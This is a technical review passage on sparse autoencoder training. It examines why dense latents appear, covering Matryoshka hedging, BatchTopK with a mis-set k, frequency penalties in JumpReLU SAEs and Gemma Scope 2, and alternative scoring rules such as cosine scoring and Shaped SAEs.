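The nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE requires each prefix to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the first prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE. A first prefix of 128 latents cannot have a latent for every feature, but its latents can reduce its reconstruction error by including parts of the missing features. Later latents can correct the final reconstruction but cannot reduce the first prefix's error. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training reduces feature absorption but increases hedging.

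The two faults have opposite effects on the encoder. Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent latent, while absorption adds a negative one, which switches the parent latent off when the child is present. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to balance them by giving each prefix a weight $\beta_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} ,$$

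where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from prefix $j$. Equal weights give the standard Matryoshka loss. If only the last weight is nonzero, the SAE is an ordinary one.

The first test used a parent feature present on 25% of samples and three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's samples. The inner prefix had one latent. When the loss on this prefix had a very large weight, the latent mixed in positive parts of the child features (hedging). A weight of zero led to absorption, and a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best weight still left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

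In this toy model, density depends on absorption and hardly on hedging. Complete absorption would leave the parent latent active only when no child is present, giving it a density of 0.15. A hedged parent latent has a density of 0.25, the same as a perfect one, because the children never occur without the parent.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained reweighted SAEs with 32,768 latents, $k = 40$ and five prefixes. Each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next one's. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better results on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and feature splitting than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE, and absorption stayed low. Results on spurious concept removal were better at higher multiples, although this benchmark should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation. The researchers could not explain the discrepancy.

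They did not count dense latents. With a multiple of 0.75, the five weights are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, whereas the standard weights are all 1. Moving a feature from the last group to the first therefore reduces the loss by about half as much as it does under the standard weights. This should weaken the tendency of frequent features to move towards the front of the dictionary, but whether it reduces the number of dense latents is unknown.

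If hedging does create dense latents, it most likely does so in the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE. A few latents there have to cover most tokens, and each may have to represent many features that share a direction, like the eight children in the earlier example. This is an inference, since the toy experiments mix a main feature with small parts of a few others, which is much less extreme than merging 50 rare features into one latent.

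### BatchTopK with the wrong k

*Sparse but Wrong* examines SAEs that have enough latents but allow too few to be active on average. Its main experiments use BatchTopK SAEs trained on artificial data where the average number of features present per sample, the true L0, is known.

In the smallest experiment, five perpendicular features are each present on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. With $k = 2$, the SAE recovered all five features perfectly. With $k = 1.8$, the SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the first feature. With negative correlations, these latents mixed in a negative component of the first feature, and without correlations there was no mixing.

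The paper proves that this must happen in a simplified TopK SAE without biases. Suppose latent $i$ is active on a token where feature $j$ is present but no active latent represents it. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ recovers part of the missing feature and lowers the squared error on that token by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two features' strengths. On other tokens the tilt raises the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

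Taken literally, the proof implies a positive share for any two features that compete in this way, whatever their correlation. In the experiments, the share has the same sign as the correlation. The proof omits the bias, which probably explains the mismatch. Once a bias supplies the average, the share depends only on the difference in how often the missing feature is present, as in the two-feature case.

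A larger experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. Since an SAE's densities add up to its L0, the average density for each $k$ follows directly:

| $k$ | Average latent density | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | Every latent mixes features, especially those for frequent features |
| 11 | 0.22, the same as the true features | The true features |
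| 18 | 0.36 | Many correct latents and some mixed ones |

(The last density assumes that enough encoder outputs are positive to fill all the places.)

With $k = 5$, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features and the same $k$ had 4.88. Comparing reconstruction error would therefore favour the wrong dictionary. An SAE whose $k$ started too low, at 2, still had many incorrect latents after $k$ rose to 11, but one whose $k$ fell from 20 to 11 recovered the true features.

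If $k$ is too high, the latents must on average be denser than the true features. In this example, the average latent would be about as dense as the most frequent true feature, so training alone could produce latents denser than any true feature. If $k$ is too low, the average latent is less dense than the average true feature, and in this example less than half as dense. Individual latents could still become denser, but the paper does not report their densities.

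In the five-feature experiment, mixing at low $k$ also goes in the opposite direction from the one the feature-mixing explanation requires. Part of a frequent feature spreads into the latents for other features, whereas the explanation needs many rare features to collect in one frequent latent.

### Finding the right k in a language model

To detect a wrong $k$ without knowing the true features, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. If several latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder vectors become more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0.

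The researchers then varied $k$ for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the layers they highlight, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that point. The measure is better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the optimum, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. It also provides little information about dense latents, because if 100 latents in a dictionary of 32,768 are dense, only 0.6% of all pairs include one.

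The paper plots histograms of how strongly training activations project onto the decoder vectors, which is the closest it comes to measuring density in a language model. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a large group of strong positive projections appeared at an L0 of 750. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. Some latents may fire very often at this L0, but the histogram pools all latents, so it cannot show whether a few of them account for the strong projections.

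*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measures latent density at high $k$. As $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, signs of dense latents appeared from $k = 256$, and there were many at $k = 512$. These latents seemed less interpretable, and ablating latents no longer had sparse effects.

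Too high a $k$ can therefore produce dense latents in a real model, but it is unlikely to cause the ones that trouble interpreters in practice. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which *Sparse but Wrong* considers too low, and Gemma 2 2B has three times as many dimensions as GPT-2 small. If the paper is right, raising L0 to 200 would give latents that mix fewer features. It would probably also give more dense latents, as in Anthropic's runs with higher $k$. Some of these could be signals previously spread over other latents, so having more dense latents would not necessarily mean the SAE is worse.

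### Planted features that are truly dense

The *Sparse but Wrong* experiments also test the dense-signal explanation, although the paper does not present them that way. All five features in the small experiment are dense by the usual threshold, as are about 40 of the 50 in the larger one. With the correct $k$, BatchTopK gave each feature its own latent. A latent can therefore be dense because it accurately represents a dense feature.

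The conditions were favourable, with perpendicular features and as many latents as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs generally fail to recover all features of artificial data unless those features are extremely sparse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticises earlier artificial tests for using only about twice as many features as dimensions, and uses 32 times as many features as dimensions in its own. Successful recovery under easy conditions shows that BatchTopK can find the true features, but gives little idea of how often it does so in a language model.

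*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents. The most frequent feature has a density of 0.4, and frequency falls roughly with the square root of a feature's rank, so about 15 features are dense. The benchmark does not report the density of latents, but its precision and recall scores contain some information about it. Precision is the fraction of a latent's active tokens that contain its matching feature, and recall is the fraction of the feature's tokens on which the latent is active. Both describe the same set of shared tokens, so

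$$\frac{\text{density of the latent}}{\text{density of its feature}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} .$$

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell, so latents generally became active more often relative to their features. Both measures are averaged over all latents, so 15 dense features would hardly affect them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as one of its measures of true quality on the same data. F1 does not distinguish the direction of the error, because a latent that is active too often can have the same score as one that is active too rarely.

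A constant offset is an even denser thing to plant, since it is present on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with TopK SAEs. Before training, the encoder output of latent $i$ is

$$\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{e}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) ,$$

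where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is large compared with the variation around it, the first term decides everything. Latents that point along $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are active on every input, and the rest are never selected. In the extreme case, with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the same 64 latents win every time and each has a density of 1.

The decoder bias could supply this offset, but it learns slowly. When the average was at least 30 times as large as the typical variation, the bias had reached only 50% to 70% of the average after two million steps, because latents had captured the offset first. Starting the bias at the centre of the data fixed this. Simon and colleagues counted dead latents rather than dense ones, but the latents' firing frequencies must sum to $k$, so when most latents are dead, the rest must fire more often on average.

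This is a clear case of training producing very dense latents without any signal that varies between tokens. It probably doesn't explain most dense latents in language models, since centring made almost no difference on GPT-2 and Pythia. A mild form of it could still contribute to the dense latents that Sun and colleagues observed close to the line of the decoder bias in Gemma 2 2B, but nobody seems to have tested this.

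Most very dense latents seem to represent variables that take values on both sides of a typical level, and none of these datasets contains such a variable. The planted features in *Sparse but Wrong* and *SynthSAEBench* are either absent or positive, so there is no reason to expect opposed pairs to form. Dorrell's simulation does produce such pairs, but it contains only one variable and uses an L1 penalty. No published study appears to plant a two-sided dense variable among thousands of sparse features and then measure the density of the latents that BatchTopK or Matryoshka training learns. No study appears to show that sparse features alone can produce a dense latent at a realistic L0, either. The feature-mixing explanation is therefore well supported on why SAEs mix features, but it has not been shown that this mixing makes latents dense.

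## What happens when the penalty or the scoring rule is changed

Testing the training-rule explanation requires keeping the activations the same and changing how the SAE is trained on them, whereas removing a component from the activations tests whether dense latents depend on the data. If dense latents appear because the common training rules have no extra penalty for frequent activation, adding one should reduce their number.

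### A penalty that grows faster than density

Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith of Google DeepMind tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, part of a 2025 research update by Smith and colleagues. They started from a JumpReLU SAE, whose average penalty is $\lambda\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$ in the training batch. Their new penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\Big(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\Big) ,$$

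where $p_0$ is a density that the experimenter chooses. For a latent much rarer than $p_0$, the bracket is close to 1, so the penalty is nearly the standard one. For a latent much more frequent than $p_0$, the penalty grows with the square of its density. Two cases show the difference, in units of $\lambda$:

| Density of the latent | Standard penalty | New penalty, $p_0 = 0.1$ | New penalty, $p_0 = 0.01$ |
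|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00204 | 0.0024 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Ratio | 100 | 294 | 1,750 |

Smith and colleagues also considered penalising only the squared density. At a fixed L0, this minimises the variance of the densities, so it would discourage very rare latents as well as very frequent ones. Keeping the linear term avoids this.

In these SAEs, the gradient of the sparsity penalty reaches only the latents' thresholds, so the direct effect of the new penalty is to raise the thresholds of frequent latents. A higher threshold removes a latent's weakest activations first. The best threshold is the activation strength $a$ at which the squared error from losing one more activation equals the penalty saved:

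$$a^2 = \lambda\Big(1+\frac{2p}{p_0}\Big) .$$

The 2 comes from differentiating $p^2$. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $1.04\lambda$ for a latent of density 0.002 and $5\lambda$ for one of density 0.2. The denser latent's activations therefore have to be more than twice as strong to be worth keeping.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with $p_0$ at 0.1 or 0.01. The new penalty eliminated most latents with a density above 0.1 and hardly changed the rest of the distribution, especially with $p_0 = 0.1$. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

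Changing the penalty removed most dense latents even though the activations were the same. This is the most direct evidence for the training-rule explanation. It also shows that an SAE can reconstruct these activations fairly well without those latents.

The effect on interpretability was less clear. Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern when they averaged automatic interpretability scores equally over all latents. When they weighted each latent by its frequency, most designs scored worse at higher L0, but SAEs with the new penalty started to improve beyond a certain L0. They had no good explanation for this. At low L0, Gated SAEs seemed to score best. Some of the improvement may come from the weighting itself, since removing heavily weighted latents with low scores raises the average even if the other latents are no easier to interpret.

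### The combination with Matryoshka training

Google DeepMind later used a frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) highlights Matryoshka training. The technical account, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives the frequency penalty more attention.

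Their main sparsity penalty is also quadratic, but in a different quantity:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L^\star\big)^2 ,$$

where $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of latents active on a token and $L^\star$ is the target. This term depends on how many latents are active, not on which ones, so it does not distinguish a dense latent from a rare one. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a secondary penalty aimed at high-frequency latents. With an aggressive version of it, they could eliminate every latent with a density above 0.1, measured on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens.

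So frequency penalties and Matryoshka training can work together, although the nested loss favours frequent latents at the start of the dictionary. The earlier formula shows how the two can offset each other. With five prefixes, the condition for keeping an activation in the first one becomes

$$5a^2 > \lambda\Big(1+\frac{2p}{p_0}\Big) .$$

At a density of 0.2 with $p_0 = 0.1$, this reduces to $a^2 > \lambda$, the condition in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE with no frequency penalty. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore need a stronger frequency penalty than other designs to suppress the same latent. This may be why only an aggressive version of the penalty removed every dense latent, though McDougall and colleagues do not give that reason.

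Gemma Scope 2 does not compare Matryoshka SAEs trained with and without the penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty hurts performance in this design. Comparing its SAEs with those in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* would not answer this, because the latter use BatchTopK and were trained on a different model.

In the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable according to an automatic test, even after latents with a density above 0.1 were removed. The 0.1 threshold therefore does not separate interpretable latents from uninterpretable ones.

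It is also unclear how to carry the penalty over to BatchTopK, because all latents share one threshold and training cannot raise it for a single frequent latent. One option would be to lower each latent's score before selection by an amount that depends on its recent density. No published test of this seems to exist.

### Into the error or into rarer latents

When a penalty removes a dense latent, the activations still contain what the latent represented. Either the SAE stops reconstructing part of it, which increases reconstruction error, or other latents represent it instead.

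The first outcome is easy to work out for the earlier example of a bell-curve variable with an opposed pair of latents. If its variance equals $\lambda$, the standard penalty puts each latent's cut-off at one standard deviation from the centre. With the new penalty and $p_0 = 0.1$, solving the threshold equation gives a cut-off of about 1.5 standard deviations:

| | Standard penalty | New penalty |
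|---|---|---|
| Density of each latent | 0.16 | 0.065 |
| Share of the variable's variance left unexplained | 20% | 49% |

The variable is exactly as dense as before and the same pair of latents still represents it, but the SAE now misses about half of the variable's variance instead of a fifth. Because neither latent now counts as dense, the change would look like a complete success if it were judged only by the number of dense latents.

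The other outcome is one that Smith and colleagues raise themselves. The penalty may simply split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The formula rewards this. If $m$ latents divide the activity of one latent of density $p$ equally between them, and no two are active together, their total penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(p+\frac{p^2}{m\,p_0}\Big) .$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, the total penalty falls from $0.6\lambda$ with one latent to $0.4\lambda$ with two and $0.3\lambda$ with four. The four latents have a density of 0.05 each. Together they use as many active places as the original latent and can give the same reconstruction.

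Four latents with the same encoder vector and different thresholds could not divide the activity in this way, however, because they would all be active on the tokens with the highest values. Their encoder vectors would also have to respond to something else, such as the subject of the text. One latent might then be active late in sentences about sport, and another late in sentences in computer code. Such latents could get better interpretability scores than the original, although they describe combinations that the model may not represent separately.

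The published measurements do not show which outcome is more common. Reconstruction was only slightly worse overall, but the total error does not show which directions got worse, and the latents that fill the places freed by dense latents can reduce the error elsewhere. The unchanged shape of the density distribution does not rule out splitting either. If each of 100 dense latents with density 0.2 split into 20 latents with density 0.01, the resulting 2,000 latents would be about 1.5% of a dictionary of 131,000, which would be hard to see in a histogram.

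Researchers could directly measure how much of the activations' variance the new SAE reconstructs in the dense subspace of an SAE trained with the standard penalty, and how many of the new SAE's latents contribute.

### Whether a penalty hides real signals

If dense latents have functions in the model, as Sun and colleagues argue, a penalty on density alone would also suppress latents that represent real signals. Smith and colleagues share this concern and suggest that some frequent latents may be legitimate and others pathological, in which case the loss would have to penalize only the pathological ones.

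A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* made a stronger version of this objection. If dense latents are basis directions for a dense subspace, they would naturally fire often and be hard to interpret one at a time. Splitting them could then improve the SAE's interpretability scores while taking it further from the model's own features. The commenter also asked why the spread of densities should matter, since the standard sparsity loss at least relates to description length, the amount of information needed to describe the activations.

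A small calculation supports the point about description length. Recording whether a latent of density 0.2 is active takes an average of 0.72 bits per token. A hundred independent latents of density 0.002 have the same average number active per token, 0.2, but recording which ones are active takes 2.1 bits. If we ignore the bits needed to record activation strengths, the dense latent therefore gives a shorter code, and a frequency penalty pushes the SAE away from it.

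In reply, members of the DeepMind team said they offered the penalty as a proof of concept and did not claim it was better than standard training. They also argued that an ad hoc training procedure is acceptable if the measures used to judge the result capture what people care about. The reader agreed but doubted that automatic interpretability scores capture this.

Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful without representing every signal with a single latent. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that the dense subspace is stable across random seeds but the individual latents within it are not, so the latents that the penalty removes were only one of several possible descriptions of that subspace. If several rarer latents still cover it, the SAE has lost little information.

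How convincing this reply is depends on what the dictionary is for. Someone looking for a latent about a particular topic doesn't need one for the model's confidence, but someone tracing why the model is uncertain about a token needs that signal, and the SAE can't help them if the signal has gone into the reconstruction error. Some of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 partly address this with a linear connection from input to output, which can carry the linear part of a layer's computation without using latents. Deng and colleagues added a similar path to their SAEs, but the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 don't have one.

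Removing dense latents with a penalty shows that they are avoidable, but not that they were meaningless, because the penalty would also remove some latents that represent real features exactly. Suppose an artificial feature is present on 40% of tokens with strength $a$. Once the bias supplies the feature's average, each activation of a latent for this feature removes $0.6a^2$ of squared error. With the standard penalty, the latent is worth keeping if $0.6a^2 > \lambda$. With the new penalty and $p_0 = 0.1$, the average penalty per activation is $5\lambda$, so the condition becomes $0.6a^2 > 5\lambda$. For any $a^2$ between $1.7\lambda$ and $8.3\lambda$, the latent is therefore worth keeping under the standard penalty but not under the new one, even though it represents the feature exactly.

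### Token norm and crowded tokens

Instead of penalizing frequent activation, one can change the score that decides which latents are active. The usual score is the dot product of the encoder vector and the input activation, which equals the product of their norms times the cosine of the angle between them. A token whose activation has a large norm therefore gets larger scores from every latent whose encoder vector points even slightly in its direction. Under BatchTopK, this can leave fewer active latents for other tokens in the batch.

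Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong score for most modern transformers. Their layers normalise the residual stream before reading it, which removes nearly all information about its overall length. The proposed score is

$$z_i = s\,\|\mathbf{x}_c\|^{\gamma}\cos(\mathbf{x}_c,\mathbf{e}_i) + a_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the activation minus the decoder bias, and training sets the scale $s$ and the exponent $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ this is a dot product with an encoder vector of fixed length, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the angle matters. Suppose one token has norm 100 and a cosine of 0.3 with some latent, and another has norm 400 and a cosine of 0.1. The dot product favours the longer token by 40 to 30, although it matches the latent less well. With $\gamma = 0.26$, the shorter token's score is about twice as high.

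That is the exponent learned in the main experiment, which used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 80$ on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. In a version where each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. All the SAEs explained about 77% of the variance. But when a classifier could use only the best latent for each concept, its accuracy rose from 66.7% with the standard score to 80.8% with a shared exponent and 81.3% with separate ones. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same for all three.

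Naihin and Stambler then matched latents between the standard SAE and a cosine-scored one. About 55,800 latents in the standard SAE had no match, and 86% of their activations occurred on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. On tokens where latents unique to the cosine-scored SAE were active, the standard SAE had an average of 328 active latents, compared with 122 for the cosine-scored SAE.

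These tokens have many active latents, but those latents need not be active on many tokens. If 100 latents are active on one token out of 100 and on no others, each has a density of only 0.01. If one latent is instead active on all 100 tokens, the total number of activations is the same, but that latent's density is 1. In the Qwen SAE, an L0 of 80 allows at most 800 latents with a density above 0.1, so nearly all of the 55,800 unmatched latents must be below that density. An unmatched latent with the dictionary's average density would be active on only about 0.4% of the high-norm tokens.

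Norm could still produce some dense latents. A latent at nearly the same angle to every token would be active on the tokens with the largest norms, which could easily be more than a tenth of the total. Cosine scoring would give every token almost the same score on that latent, so the latent could no longer distinguish high-norm tokens from the rest. Cosine scoring could also make other latents denser, because low-norm tokens would activate them more easily. Naihin and Stambler analyse norm quartiles rather than densities, so the net effect on density is unknown.

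However, cosine scoring should not remove every dense signal. For example, the nullspace signal that regulates confidence changes the residual stream's direction as well as its length, and a cosine score can still detect the change in direction.

Some of the results also make the mechanism less clear. The standard SAE's reconstructions of high-norm tokens were 9.5 times as long as the activations. A reconstruction that long has a squared error of at least 72 times the activation's squared length. If every token in the top quarter were reconstructed this way, the total error would be many times the variance, not 23% of it. The 9.5 and 23% figures must therefore come from different samples or from different ways of averaging over tokens.

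Naihin and Stambler also conclude that the standard SAE never learns many of the features that help with probing. Yet when they applied the cosine score to a trained standard SAE without changing its weights, probing improved to match an SAE trained with that score. At least some of the useful directions must already have been in the dictionary, but the dot product did not activate them on the right inputs.

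Competition between tokens cannot fully explain the improvement either, because cosine scoring still improved probing by 5 to 7 percentage points with TopK, which selects latents separately for each token. A token's norm multiplies all its dot products equally, so apart from the biases it cannot change their order. The improvement must have another cause, such as encoder vectors of different lengths. With AbsoluteTopK, which allows negative activations, the improvement was 12 to 14 points. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, the source of most of the evidence on dense latents.

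### Reshaping the activations

*Shaped SAEs* changes both the activations and the score. One method keeps only the directions in which a small change has the largest average effect on the model's final layer. For Gemma 2 2B, it keeps 1,536 of the 2,304 dimensions. The other method, the Matched Filter SAE, learns a linear transformation of the activations together with the dictionary. In the transformed space, each latent detects and reconstructs its component with the same unit-length vector and has no individual bias. A latent therefore cannot be selected just because it has a long encoder vector or a large bias.

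On SAEBench's probing tasks, the Matched Filter SAE did better than existing SAEs. Keeping only the high-effect directions helped slightly when the classifier could use very few latents, but not otherwise. On a second set of probing tasks, the gains were marginal.

The published comparisons cover probing, not density, and better probing does not imply fewer dense latents. Both methods use TopK, so at the same $k$ and dictionary size the average density stays the same if enough latents have positive scores. Only the distribution of activity across latents could change.

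Removing low-effect directions would reduce the number of dense latents only if dense signals were concentrated in those directions. The confidence signal might well remain, because the method measures effects on the final residual stream, not directly on the logits. A direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero can still have a large effect on the final residual stream.

The learned transformation could matter more. If it shrank the directions with the largest variance, a variable that varies on every token would less often be among the $k$ strongest, and its latents could fall below the density threshold. But the loss still measures error in the original activations, so training still strongly rewards representing large components. Counting latents with density above 0.1 in the Matched Filter SAEs and in TopK baselines at the same $k$ would show which effect is stronger.
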